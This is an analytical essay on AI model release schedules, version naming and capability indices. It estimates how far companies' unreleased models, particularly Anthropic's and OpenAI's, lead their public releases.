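Companies can benefit from using a model privately, which encourages them to delay its release. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote on 5 September that Astra was probably the company's biggest competitive advantage before its general release. He said productivity had risen so much that OpenAI had brought some plans forward by six months. A manager's praise for a new product is weak evidence of how large the gain was, but it does show that at least one senior person at OpenAI saw an advantage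 in having the model first.

Liberty (2026), in *Living One Model Ahead*, asks whether such an advantage can renew itself. If each private model helps its company build the next one before competitors catch up, releasing the older model does not close the gap. Liberty also points out that a company has to learn to use a model well, so a slightly weaker model may achieve more in an organisation that has built its work around it.

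### Two release rules

Two simple rules show how a company's choice of dates changes what the public sees. Suppose again that the internal frontier rises by r points a year. Under a calendar rule, the company releases its best model every T years. Under a lead rule, it releases a model whenever its internal frontier is L points above its last release. The gaps and steps are then

calendar rule: gap = T, step = r × T

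lead rule: gap = L / r, step = L

The results below are for a release every three months under the calendar rule and a required lead of three points under the lead rule.

| Pace of research | Calendar rule: gap | Calendar rule: step | Lead rule: gap | Lead rule: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 points a year | 3 months | 1.75 points | 5.1 months | 3 points |
| 14 points a year | 3 months | 3.5 points | 2.6 months | 3 points |
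| 28 points a year | 3 months | 7 points | 1.3 months | 3 points |

When research speeds up, a company following the calendar rule releases models with larger steps between them, while a company following the lead rule leaves shorter gaps between releases. Tracking only the steps or only the gaps would therefore miss the change at one of the two companies. Dividing the step by the gap gives the right pace in every row.

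A company can also change its release schedule. If it switches from a release every four months to one every two months while research continues at the same pace, each model will improve half as much on the last. Customers may complain that the updates have become disappointing, while other people cite the faster releases as a sign that progress is accelerating, even though only the schedule has changed.

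The rules also differ in what a long wait between releases suggests about research. Under the lead rule, a slowdown from 14 to 7 points a year doubles the wait, so an unusually long one is evidence that research has slowed. A company on a fixed calendar releases on time even if its researchers have achieved little. If a company releases a model only when a rival overtakes it, the wait depends on the rival's progress.

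The ECI records happen to resemble what the lead rule would produce. Between o1 in December 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, the record rose by 7.3 points in four steps over 233 days. Between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5, it rose by 12.5 points in seven steps over 306 days. The average step was 1.8 points in both periods, but the average gap fell from 58 days to 44, so the pace rose from about 11 to 15 points a year. This acceleration isn't visible from the size of the steps alone. It is also uncertain, because errors of a point or two in the scores at either end of these periods could account for it. The records also come from several companies, each with its own reasons for choosing a release date.

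### Will companies release less?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects unreleased models to pull further ahead of released ones. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2 December 2026), he first observes that a constant lag hides more progress when progress is faster. A two-month lag hides 2.3 points at the current pace and would hide 4.7 points at twice that pace.

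Patel also thinks the lag itself will grow, because releasing a model will become more burdensome for companies and benefit them less. Before a launch, they have to build classifiers and user interfaces, arrange secure access with cloud partners, and deal with publicity and legal questions. They also have to train the model in skills that customers want but AI research does not need, such as designing slides. This work takes effort away from using the model to develop its successor. Once models can take over whole office jobs, each launch may also provoke the public and the government. Patel argues that a company that expects to reach superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) first will expect more long-term revenue from getting there than from selling somewhat more of its current product. If the pace doubled and the lag also doubled, to four months, the lag would be worth 9.3 points.

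Some employees also see safety as a reason to hold models back. Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm* (Axios, 24 November) that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest unreleased models can be released safely. The report draws on more than two dozen anonymous sources familiar with the internal debates. According to them, people at both companies have discussed keeping future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. The report does not establish how common these views are.

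An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that it may hold back even if that hurts the company. Employees who worry about the risks fear that executives will put profits first and release the models anyway.

Revenue is the strongest reason to doubt that companies will stop releasing their best models. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from late June, when Fable 5 was unavailable, predicted longer release lags, mainly because governments move slowly and more capable models need more vetting. Its author saw perhaps a 10% chance that Mythos-level models would be the last generation open to everyone. A commenter asked how companies could keep their revenue growing exponentially without releasing better models. The author answered that wider use of existing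 models might be enough for a while, and that companies could show investors their best work in private.

So far, both companies have kept releasing stronger models. Fable 5 returned within days of the post, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored higher on the ECI, and Fable 5.2 followed in November. Patel's forecast could still be right, because it concerns a time when AI does far more of the research and private use is worth more.

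The gap between private and public models could also grow without progress appearing to stall. Another commenter suggested that companies could keep their largest models private and sell smaller ones trained on the larger models' outputs, a technique known as distillation. Public models would then keep improving even as the private ones moved further ahead.

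## How do version names and small releases change how big progress looks?

Many people judge AI progress by comparing each new model with the one before it in the numbering. They expected GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, to bring another jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and many concluded from the result that progress was slowing. On the ECI, GPT-5 scored 24 points higher than GPT-4 but only 3 points higher than o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months earlier.

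### What a version number means

A company can give a model any number it likes, but OpenAI's numbers used to roughly track training compute (the amount of computation in a model's final training run). According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole number. Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, describes the same pattern in half steps, where GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 each supposedly had ten times the effective compute of the model before.

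GPT-5 broke the pattern because OpenAI probably trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5. New methods for reasoning models had made post-training, the shorter rounds of training after the main run, much more useful. Epoch AI gives a rough example in which a model with $20 million of main training and $2 million of post-training uses these methods to match one that would otherwise have needed $200 million of main training and the same post-training. Outsiders could therefore infer little about the size of the training run from the number 5.

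Models with the same version number can also differ widely in ability. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7 and GPT-5.5 Instant scores 143.6. That 18-point gap is about three quarters of the rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5. GPT-5.5 Instant scores 6 points lower than GPT-5, even though it came out nine months later and has a higher version number.

### One rise, several comparisons

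The table lists OpenAI's main models from GPT-4 to GPT-5, with scores from the same data. The last two columns show GPT-5's lead over each earlier model, in points and as an average gain per year.

| Model | Release date | ECI | GPT-5's lead in points | Average gain per year up to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 126.2 | 23.8 | 9.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 9 April 2024 | 127.6 | 22.4 | 16.9 |
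| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 128.8 | 21.2 | 17.2 |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 135.8 | 14.2 | 15.8 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | 7.3 | 11.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | 137.6 | 12.4 | 28.1 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 | 2.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | – | – |

The step from o3 to GPT-5 accounts for 12% of the rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5. It took 13% of the time, 113 of 877 days, so its pace was about average for the whole period. GPT-5 looked like a small advance on o3 mainly because o3 had come out so recently.

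The rise was uneven. The first version of GPT-4 Turbo scored 126.0, no better than GPT-4, and GPT-4o, released fourteen months after GPT-4, was only 2.6 points ahead of it. Most of the rise, 18.3 points, came in the eleven months between GPT-4o and o3. OpenAI named o1 and o3 outside the GPT numbering, so people waiting for the next whole number could easily overlook the models with the largest gains.

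The names were also a poor guide to the models' order. GPT-4o and o3 have similar names, but o3 was far stronger. GPT-4.1 came out after GPT-4.5, in April 2025, and scored almost the same (137.5). GPT-4.5 scored 5 points lower than o1, which had come out ten weeks earlier. The table shows such a high pace from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 because GPT-4.5 was well behind OpenAI's best model at the time.

A different release plan would have made GPT-5 look more impressive. In February 2025, OpenAI planned to build o3 into GPT-5 rather than release it separately, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI plans GPT-4.5 release within weeks, sets stage for GPT-5*. If it had kept to that plan, the same research would have put GPT-5 7.3 points above OpenAI's previous best model instead of about 3. GPT-5 would still have raised the record across all companies only slightly, because xAI's Grok 4 had reached 146.9 in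 July.

Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress* argues that progress had felt slow because releases were frequent and each step was smaller, although the steps added up to a large change. This pattern has continued. Epoch AI's *GPT-5* page shows the model falling from first of 136 models at its release to 71st of 242. The best ECI on the page is 173, which is 23 points above GPT-5's. The public frontier has therefore risen almost as far since GPT-5 as it did between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and in at most sixteen months instead of twenty-nine. No single record set after GPT-5 and up to August 2026 added more than 3.2 points.

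### Was the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 larger?

A fairer test of GPT-5 compares its gain over GPT-4 with GPT-4's gain over GPT-3. *New Scientist* reported that on many benchmarks GPT-5's gain was smaller. Alex Wilkins, who wrote the article, gave two examples for Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, GPT-3 scored 44% and GPT-4 86%, and GPT-5 added only a few points. On HumanEval, a programming test, GPT-3 scored 0%, GPT-4 67% and GPT-5 93.4%.

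GPT-5 had little room to improve on these tests, since a model can gain at most 14 points over a score of 86%. On HumanEval, the error rate fell from 100% to 33% with GPT-4 and then to 6.6% with GPT-5, a threefold cut followed by a fivefold one. MMLU is better evidence for the critics. GPT-4 cut the error rate there by a factor of four, from 56% to 14%, while o3, shortly before GPT-5, only halved it to 7%.

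Epoch AI tried to avoid this problem by using different benchmarks for each generation, choosing tests that were widely cited at the time and hard for the earlier model. For GPT-4 to GPT-5, these included GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions), MATH Level 5 and a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition. It measured the gains in percentage points and found large improvements in both generations.

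This method can't show which generation gained more, because choosing tests that the earlier model found hard makes a large gain likely both times. Epoch AI also calls the comparison naive and subjective, and notes that a rise from 90% to 95% may be harder than one from 50% to 55%. Epoch AI had no scores for the original GPT-4 on some tests, so it used the June 2023 version for GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5, and the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo for the mock AIME. It treats the resulting gains as loose lower bounds because it assumes the updates were at least as good as the original. That may not hold for the June version, whose ECI is about 4 points lower than the original's, though the margins of error overlap.

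The choice of benchmark can strongly affect how big progress looks. Suppose, as an invented example, that three model generations have capabilities of 104, 126 and 148, so that both steps are 22 points. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 115 and a slope of 0.2, they would score 10%, 90% and 99.9%. On one with a difficulty of 137 and the same slope, they would score 0.1%, 10% and 90%. Progress seems to nearly stop on the first benchmark and to accelerate sharply on the second, even though the two steps are equal.

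A measure without a ceiling gives a better comparison. Epoch AI calculated from METR's results that GPT-4's time horizon was 36 times GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's. In Obsolete's figures, the horizon grew from nine seconds to about five minutes and then to 2 hours 17 minutes. The second multiple is smaller, but it took 29 months instead of 34. On average, the horizon doubled every 6.6 months from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and every 6.2 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5. By this measure, progress per month was about the same in both generations.

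The ECI gives a similar result, with more uncertainty. In Epoch AI's older table, which covers models up to December 2025, InstructGPT, an improved GPT-3 from January 2022, scores 104.6. GPT-4 scores 125.8 and GPT-5 scores 150, so the step from InstructGPT to GPT-4 is about 21 points and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is about 24. The original GPT-3 was probably weaker than InstructGPT, so starting from it would probably make the first step larger. InstructGPT's 90% range runs from 80 to 112, which is too wide to tell which step was bigger.

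Most people who remember GPT-4 as a shock were comparing it with GPT-3.5, the model ChatGPT launched on, rather than with GPT-3. GPT-3.5 scores 118.6 in the same table, so the upgrade they noticed in March 2023 was about 7 points. GPT-5 leads GPT-4 by more than three times that. Even with wide margins of error on the older scores, this supports Obsolete's view that the later jump was probably larger.

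Some defenders of GPT-5 claimed more progress than the scores support. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer quoted in Zvi's *GPT-5*, thought that models had improved more between April 2024 and April 2025 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The ECI rose by 19.5 points from GPT-4 Turbo to o3, slightly less than from InstructGPT to GPT-4. But Ball was also talking about usefulness, which the index doesn't measure directly.

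### How GPT-5 got its name

Two former OpenAI employees told Fortune that Orion, which the company released as GPT-4.5, was originally supposed to be GPT-5 (Nusca, 2025, *What caused OpenAI's $19.6 billion pivot*). Epoch AI also considers this likely. Orion reportedly improved too little on GPT-4, which contributed to reports of slowing progress in late 2024. But the name GPT-4.5 would also have fitted the old naming pattern if the model had about ten times GPT-4's compute.

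OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned at the launch that GPT-4.5 "won't crush benchmarks". The company's technical paper said it was not a frontier model, but OpenAI deleted that line a few hours later, according to Fortune (2025). The description was accurate, since o1, a reasoning model, had a higher score. But GPT-4.5 was the best model without reasoning so far, 2 points above Epoch AI's trend line for such models. The disappointment came partly from comparing it with reasoning models.

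Timothy Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, thought of GPT-4.5 as the model everyone had expected to be GPT-5. He argued that OpenAI should probably have called o1 GPT-5 instead, because it performed dramatically better than earlier models. Wildeford agreed, while one commentator Zvi quotes would have chosen o3. If OpenAI had given o1 the name, the new generation would have arrived 21 months after GPT-4, with a gain of 16.5 points. The model it released as GPT-5 in August 2025 might then have been a point release that few people expected to be revolutionary.

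Wildeford also repeats a rumour that OpenAI at some point considered each of GPT-4.5, o1 and o3 for the name. The rumour is weaker evidence than the former employees' account, which concerns only GPT-4.5. In late 2024, The Information thought OpenAI might instead start selling GPT models with reasoning under the "o" name.

Timothy Lee argued that by early 2025 OpenAI needed to release something called GPT-5 but had no model that could meet the expectations. It instead used the name to relaunch ChatGPT as a simpler product. Users had previously picked from a confusing list of models, but GPT-5 combined a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them for each question.

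### What the critics got right

GPT-5 got a harsh reception. The *Financial Times* asked whether AI was "hitting a wall", and *The New Yorker* asked what would happen if AI didn't get much better. TechTalks' *OpenAI's GPT-5* (2025) reported the AI researcher Yannic Kilcher's comparison with Samsung's Galaxy phones, whose new versions bring a slightly better camera or a faster processor. *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025), published on launch day, described a shift from large gains to small ones across the industry. The name was part of the problem because, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #61* explains, people had used "GPT-5" since 2023 to mean whatever the next generation of AI would be.

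OpenAI also made the launch worse by removing its older models without warning and releasing a router that was broken at first. Zvi argues that many people judged the fast model when they should have tried the reasoning one. Wildeford estimates that about 98% of ChatGPT's users paid nothing, and the free service did not seem to include the longer form of reasoning. The ECI of 150 is for GPT-5 with its reasoning set to high, so most users probably used a weaker model than the one in the charts.

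None of this answers the critics' best argument, which is that GPT-5 improved little on o3, whatever its name. Gary Marcus, in *GPT-5 hot take*, acknowledged good progress on many fronts but called the model "still part of the pack". He pointed out that Grok 4 beat it on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles. Epoch AI's page confirms this, with 16% for Grok 4, 10% for GPT-5 and 5% for o3-pro, the more powerful version of o3. (The best score there has since reached 96%.)

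The critics were right that the step from o3 to GPT-5 was small on the ECI. GPT-5 scored 2.9 points higher than o3 after 113 days, while the trend of 14 points a year would have given 4.3. Because o3's score is uncertain, the true gain could be anywhere from 1.5 to 4.7 points, so the pace may have been normal. GPT-5 is almost exactly on Epoch AI's trend line, which reaches 150.1 on GPT-5's release date. The step was small because o3 had been 1.4 points above the line.

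METR's results are similar. It measured a time horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, which is about one and a half times as long. At the rate of growth between those two releases, the horizon would double every 197 days. That is slower than the 131 days METR later estimated for models since 2023, but about equal to its average since 2019. Wildeford had used earlier trends to predict 2 hours 54 minutes for GPT-5, with a 90% range of 1.4 to 4.4 hours, and the result was well inside that range.

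The small step from o3 to GPT-5 was still some evidence about the pace of research. After OpenAI showed o3's results in December 2024, some people thought reasoning models might improve extremely fast in 2025. Wildeford argues that if they had, GPT-5 would have been a leap, so its modest gain was strong evidence against this. Timothy Lee went further, suggesting that reasoning methods might be reaching diminishing returns, though he said it was hard to be certain. Four months after GPT-5's release, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 5.1 points higher, a gain slightly above the trend rate, so the slower stretch after o3 did not last.

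In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, Newport argued that larger models had once improved at almost everything, while newer post-training methods brought gains on narrower types of task. This objection can't be settled with the ECI. Wildeford notes that benchmarks favour the tasks where these methods work best, since both need problems with answers that are easy to check. An index of such benchmarks may therefore overstate how much models have improved at other work. The objection applies to the rise from GPT-4o to o3 at least as much as to the last step to GPT-5.

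GPT-5 was also OpenAI's attempt to make a good model cheap. Altman said the company could have built another giant model but lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone who would want it. According to Obsolete, processing a million tokens cost $37.50 with GPT-4 and $3.44 with GPT-5. Capability scores don't reflect this elevenfold drop in price.

Disappointment with GPT-5 spread to Washington within days. Obsolete expressed concern that it was already affecting policy, and noted that the government allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chips to China soon afterwards. Zvi also thought the disappointment was dangerous, but replied that officials had wanted such policies for months and that GPT-5 had only given them a new talking point.

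### Names and steps in 2026

The table shows how much the ECI changed with each new number in two series of models between August 2025 and July 2026.

| Change of version | Days between releases | Step in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 98 | −0.4 |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 28 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 84 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 49 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | 77 | 2.4 |
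| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | 73 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7 | 70 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8 | 42 | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 to 5 | 57 | 3.9 |

When a version number rose by 0.1, the change in score ranged from a slight fall to a rise of 5 points. The largest gain was from Opus 4.5 to 4.6, and it was bigger than the gain from the later release with a new whole number. GPT-5.2 came four weeks after GPT-5.1 and improved on it by more than GPT-5 had improved on o3, but it got far less attention. Errors of a point or two affect all these differences, but the 90% ranges for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 don't overlap.

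Opus 4.7 is the clearest case of a company giving a new version number to a model that was not its best. Anthropic released it on 16 April 2026, nine days after announcing Claude Mythos Preview, and described it as "less broadly capable" than that model. Anthropic used Opus 4.7 to test the safeguards planned for Mythos-class models, and had experimented with reducing its hacking abilities during training. Customers who followed the Opus series saw a gain of about 1 point in ten weeks, compared with the almost 3 points expected from the trend. Over the same period, Anthropic reported "a striking leap" in benchmark scores for Mythos Preview, which most of those customers could not use.

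Version numbers are also hard to compare between a company's product lines. Claude Sonnet 5 came out a month after Claude Opus 4.8 and scored almost 2 points lower. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5.5 performs at the level of Claude Fable 5.1 on most work.

OpenAI's next whole-number release, GPT-6 Astra, repeated the pattern of GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* introduced the model as "a new generation of intelligence". In the ECI scores that Epoch AI reported after the launch, Astra was 16 points ahead of GPT-5, but GPT-5.6 Sol had already gained 12 of those points. Artificial Analysis's index at first showed no gain over Sol, but on 9 September it put Astra 6 points ahead of Sol and level with Claude Fable 5.1 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

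## How far ahead of public models are the unreleased ones?

In November 2026, Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 on the AECI, 6.9 points more than Claude Fable 5.2, its best released model. The figures come from charts that Anthropic's chief science officer published on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responds to similar data from OpenAI and remarks that labs rarely share such data. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the charts, lists the scores. For most other dates and companies, outsiders have to estimate the lead from release dates, insiders' remarks and the results that companies choose to publish.

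### Known cases

The table lists the best-documented cases up to 5 December 2026. A date is marked "firm" if the company announced it or a public release establishes it. The other dates are estimates, or show only that a model existed by then.

| Model | What existed inside the company | Outsiders learned of it | Outsiders could use it | Wait for the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Main training run finished, about August 2022 | 14 March 2023 (firm) | 14 March 2023 (firm) | about 7 months |
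| o1 | A forerunner called Q*, by November 2023 | November 2023, through press reports | 12 September 2024, as o1-preview (firm) | about 10 months, counted from Q* |
| o3 | Test results, by 20 December 2024 (firm) | 20 December 2024 (firm) | 16 April 2025 (firm) | 117 days |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | Gold-medal result, July 2025 | 19 July 2025 (firm) | No known release of this model | unknown |
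| Claude Mythos Preview | Wide use by employees from 24 February 2026 (firm) | 7 April 2026 (firm) | Partners on 7 April, everyone on 9 June through Claude Fable 5 (firm) | 105 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Finished version, probably by mid-June 2026 | 26 June 2026 (firm) | Partners on 26 June, everyone on 9 July (firm) | at least 13 days |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | In existence by 15 July 2026 | 14 August 2026 (firm) | No release planned | – |
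| Anthropic's August model | August 2026 | By 4 December 2026 | Not yet | at least 96 days so far |
| Anthropic's September model | September 2026 | By 4 December 2026 | Not yet | at least 66 days so far |
| Anthropic's November model | November 2026 | By 4 December 2026 | Not yet | at least 5 days so far |

The two longest waits are the least certain. Both come from Buck and Anders's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research. The seven months for GPT-4 start at the end of the main training run, before the further training that made the model usable, so the wait between a usable model and its release was shorter. The ten months for o1 start in November 2023, when OpenAI had a research project called Q*. Buck and Anders infer from the project's existence that OpenAI had the essentials of o1 by then,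 but it may not yet have had a finished model.

The choice of starting point can change the answer severalfold. In January 2025, Dario Amodei wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training took place nine to twelve months earlier. Anthropic had released versions of that model in June and October 2024, and Amodei didn't specify which one he meant. The wait between training and release could therefore have been anywhere from two to nine months.

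For Mythos Preview, the dates are firm at both ends. Outsiders had official test results 42 days after employees started using it widely, and some knew of it sooner. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), a post written at the start of April, before the announcement, already discusses Mythos and an OpenAI model called Spud. The 105 days are the wait for a comparable model rather than for the same one, because Fable 5 was a later model of the same class. The two have the same pretraining loss, 0.250. (Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after its main training run, so lower is better.)

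The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that outsiders learned of Model 2 from a risk report Anthropic published on 14 August, which described the situation as of 15 July. Anthropic had no plans to release the model.

Public models can overtake a private model even if the company never releases it. Anthropic's unreleased August model scored 175.8, and Claude Opus 5.5, which 机器之心 dates to September, scored 177.4. That date may be wrong, because the same article also puts Fable 5.2 in September, while Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November. Still, customers had a better model than the August one by 9 November at the latest. The August model may have been an early version of Fable 5.2, since their pretraining losses are almost identical (0.238 and 0.237), but this is only a guess from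 two numbers.

The table's rows don't all measure the same thing and aren't a random sample, so the drop from seven months for GPT-4 to a few weeks for Sol doesn't establish that waits have shrunk. The table can't include a model that a company neither released nor mentioned, and Google and Meta are missing because they have disclosed too little.

### Anthropic's average lead

The gap between a company's unreleased and public models grows between releases, so in November 2026 Jacob Brinton calculated an average. Brinton used a chart of AECI scores from METR's assessment of Anthropic to compare the company's best internal model with its best public one on each day from late February to late September. The internal model was ahead by about 5 points on average.

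Averaging by day weights each model by how long it led. This is the right way to describe what a person would find on a random date, but a few long waits can determine the result. For about half of the roughly seven-month period, the best public Anthropic model was one from before Fable 5, while employees already had Mythos Preview. The 200 or so daily differences therefore contain only a handful of independent observations.

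The period also starts at about the time employees got Mythos Preview, which was an unusually large improvement over the previous model. Starting a few months earlier would probably have given a lower average.

The dates and scores are approximate because they were taken from a chart. The lead also excludes any model that isn't on the chart, so the true internal frontier may have been higher. Leaving out the June withdrawal of Fable 5 hardly affects the average lead. The withdrawal lasted 18 full days, so counting it would add less than 0.1 to the average for each point by which customers' next-best model was worse.

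The AECI may understate the practical difference. 机器之心 notes that Anthropic tested its models in their best internal configuration, while customers use Fable with safeguards that block some harmless requests. The index can also overstate what the public is missing, because Brinton's comparison covers only Anthropic. When a rival has the best public model, Anthropic's unreleased models are further ahead of its own public models than of the rival's.

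Kaplan's figures make it possible to check the average against later dates.

| Date in 2026 | Best internal model | Best public Anthropic model | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of August | 175.8 | Fable 5, 169.9 | 5.9 |
| 1 September, if the next internal model was not ready | 175.8 | Fable 5.1, 174.6 | 1.2 |
| End of September | 181.8 | Opus 5.5, 177.4 | 4.4 |
| End of November | 186.3 | Fable 5.2, 179.4 | 6.9 |

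The second row uses the date on Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 as the model's release date. If the September model was already in use by then, the lead on that day was 7.2 points instead of 1.2. So if we know only the month an internal model came into use, the lead on a particular day can be off by 6 points, which is more than the average lead. Still, most of these values are close to 5, and the latest is somewhat higher.

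### From points to months

To turn a lead in points into months, we have to divide it by a rate of progress, and there are two plausible rates. Anthropic's scores used to rise by about 15 points a year. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimates that they have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, which is about 29 points a year. The average lead is then

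5 / 15 × 12 = 4.0 months

5 / 29 × 12 = 2.1 months

At the older pace, Anthropic would have needed four months to make the progress that separated its internal models from its public ones. At the newer pace, it needed about two, so two months is the better estimate of how long ago its best internal models were at the public level. That estimate is uncertain because METR's 95% range for the newer pace is 1.5 to 2.8 times the older one, which gives anything from 1.4 to 2.7 months.

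For Fable 5.2, we can estimate the delay without assuming a rate. It scored 179.4 and came out on 9 November. Anthropic's internal model from August was below that level, and the one from September was above it. If the September model was the first to pass 179.4, Anthropic had a model at that level 40 to 69 days before the public did. This estimate agrees with the two-month figure, although it describes the lead on a release day, when the lead should be smallest. By the end of November, the September model was 61 to 90 days old, and the public still had nothing better than Fable 5.2.

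The same distinction explains how people can disagree about the lead while agreeing about the facts. If progress is steady, the average lead in time is the release lag plus half the interval between releases. Anthropic's three Fable models came out about eleven weeks apart, so half an interval is 38 days. A total lead of 5 points at 29 points a year is 63 days, which leaves only 25 days for the lag. Someone who thinks that Anthropic releases its models within a month of finishing them and someone who thinks that its internal frontier is two months ahead could both be right. (Opus 5.5 came out between two of the Fable models and beat the earlier one. Counting it would shorten the average interval and lengthen the implied lag.)

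The lead in points and the lead in months can also move in opposite directions. Suppose a company cuts its average lead from four months to three while its research speeds up from 15 to 29 points a year. Its customers would wait a month less for each level of capability, but the lead would grow from 5 points to more than 7.

### Why the estimates disagree

Buck and Anders argue that companies now release models fairly soon after they finish training and testing them, because competition has become stronger. OpenAI could keep GPT-4 unreleased for seven months when it had no close rival, but they doubt it could do so again. They wrote this after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which they regarded as only a partial exception because Anthropic published the model's test results long before any general release.

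Their post is better known for another number, 2.5 months, which is an estimate of how useful inside information is, not of the lag. Buck imagines choosing between a job at a leading AI company, with access to its private information, and a crystal ball that shows what he will know as an outsider some months from now. He guesses that the two would be equally useful for making AI go well if the crystal ball showed 2.5 months ahead. He thinks the most valuable inside information is about safety training and how the companies behave, with model capabilities second, so the number could stay at 2.5 months even if companies released every model on the day they finished it. He is unusually well connected and hears many rumours, so the same job would teach most other people more.

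METR has come closest to measuring the gap directly across several companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave its testers access to their most capable internal models. METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for public models and thought 16 hours or more was likely for internal ones. That difference is at least 0.42 of a doubling, or about 54 days of progress with a doubling time of 131 days. This figure is closer to a minimum than a best estimate, because METR's measurements were unreliable above 16 hours.

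*My picture of the present in AI* uses a stricter time horizon, with a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. It guesses that at the start of April this horizon was a bit over an hour for the best public models and a bit under two hours for the best internal ones. If the internal horizon was 1.5 to 2 times the public one, and the 80% horizon doubles as fast as the 50% one, the lead was between two and a half and a little over four months. The post presents these as best guesses, some highly speculative. But an estimate somewhat above METR's is plausible for this date, since Anthropic was then using Mythos Preview and the public had nothing comparable.

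Some outsiders put the lead at a few weeks to three months. That fits the wait for individual finished models, which ranged from about three weeks for Sol to three and a half months for the class of Mythos Preview. Others assume about six months. GPT-4's seven months would support that estimate, but only when counting from the end of the main training run. The November lead of 6.9 points also works out to 5.5 months at the old rate of 15 points a year, but only 2.9 months at the new rate.

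The main evidence against unreleased models being generally six months ahead of public ones is how people at the companies behave. Staff at OpenAI have used Anthropic's public coding tools, which would be strange if they had much better ones of their own. Their internal models could have been unfinished and awkward to use, or OpenAI could have been behind in coding. *My picture of the present in AI* says Anthropic's public models may have been more useful for engineering than OpenAI's internal ones.

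A company's unreleased models can be well ahead of its own products without being ahead of its competitors' products. In Kaplan's data for November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has an AECI of 176.4, 3 points below Anthropic's Fable 5.2. An unreleased OpenAI model would therefore have to beat Astra by more than 3 points to be better than what anyone could buy from Anthropic. The real gap may be smaller, because Anthropic tested OpenAI's models only in their public configuration.

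OpenAI had a stronger unreleased model in November, at least by pretraining loss. 机器之心 reports that the model had a loss of 0.732 on OpenAI's own code, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic had no capability score for the unreleased model, and we can't calculate one from the loss. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, 0.904, but AECI scores of 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning, which is where o1 and o3 made most of their gains.

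Insiders may also get more out of the same model. *The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) compares a lab's 36-hour research run, which used 31 million tokens, with a $200 monthly plan, which gives a subscriber at most about 3 million in the same time. No index of models includes this tenfold difference. A company that released every model immediately could still achieve more with them than its customers.

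The competition argument has an exception for a company that pulls clearly ahead, for example because its AI speeds up its research. Buck and Anders expect the insiders' advantage to shrink at first but to grow again if this happens. Anthropic's decision to keep Model 2 for itself fits this exception, but one model is weak evidence, and the company released Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 within the next four months.

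### Results from unreleased models

Companies have also begun to publish what their unreleased models can do, most often in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which had solved or made progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. About 45% of the manuscripts came with proofs that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project.

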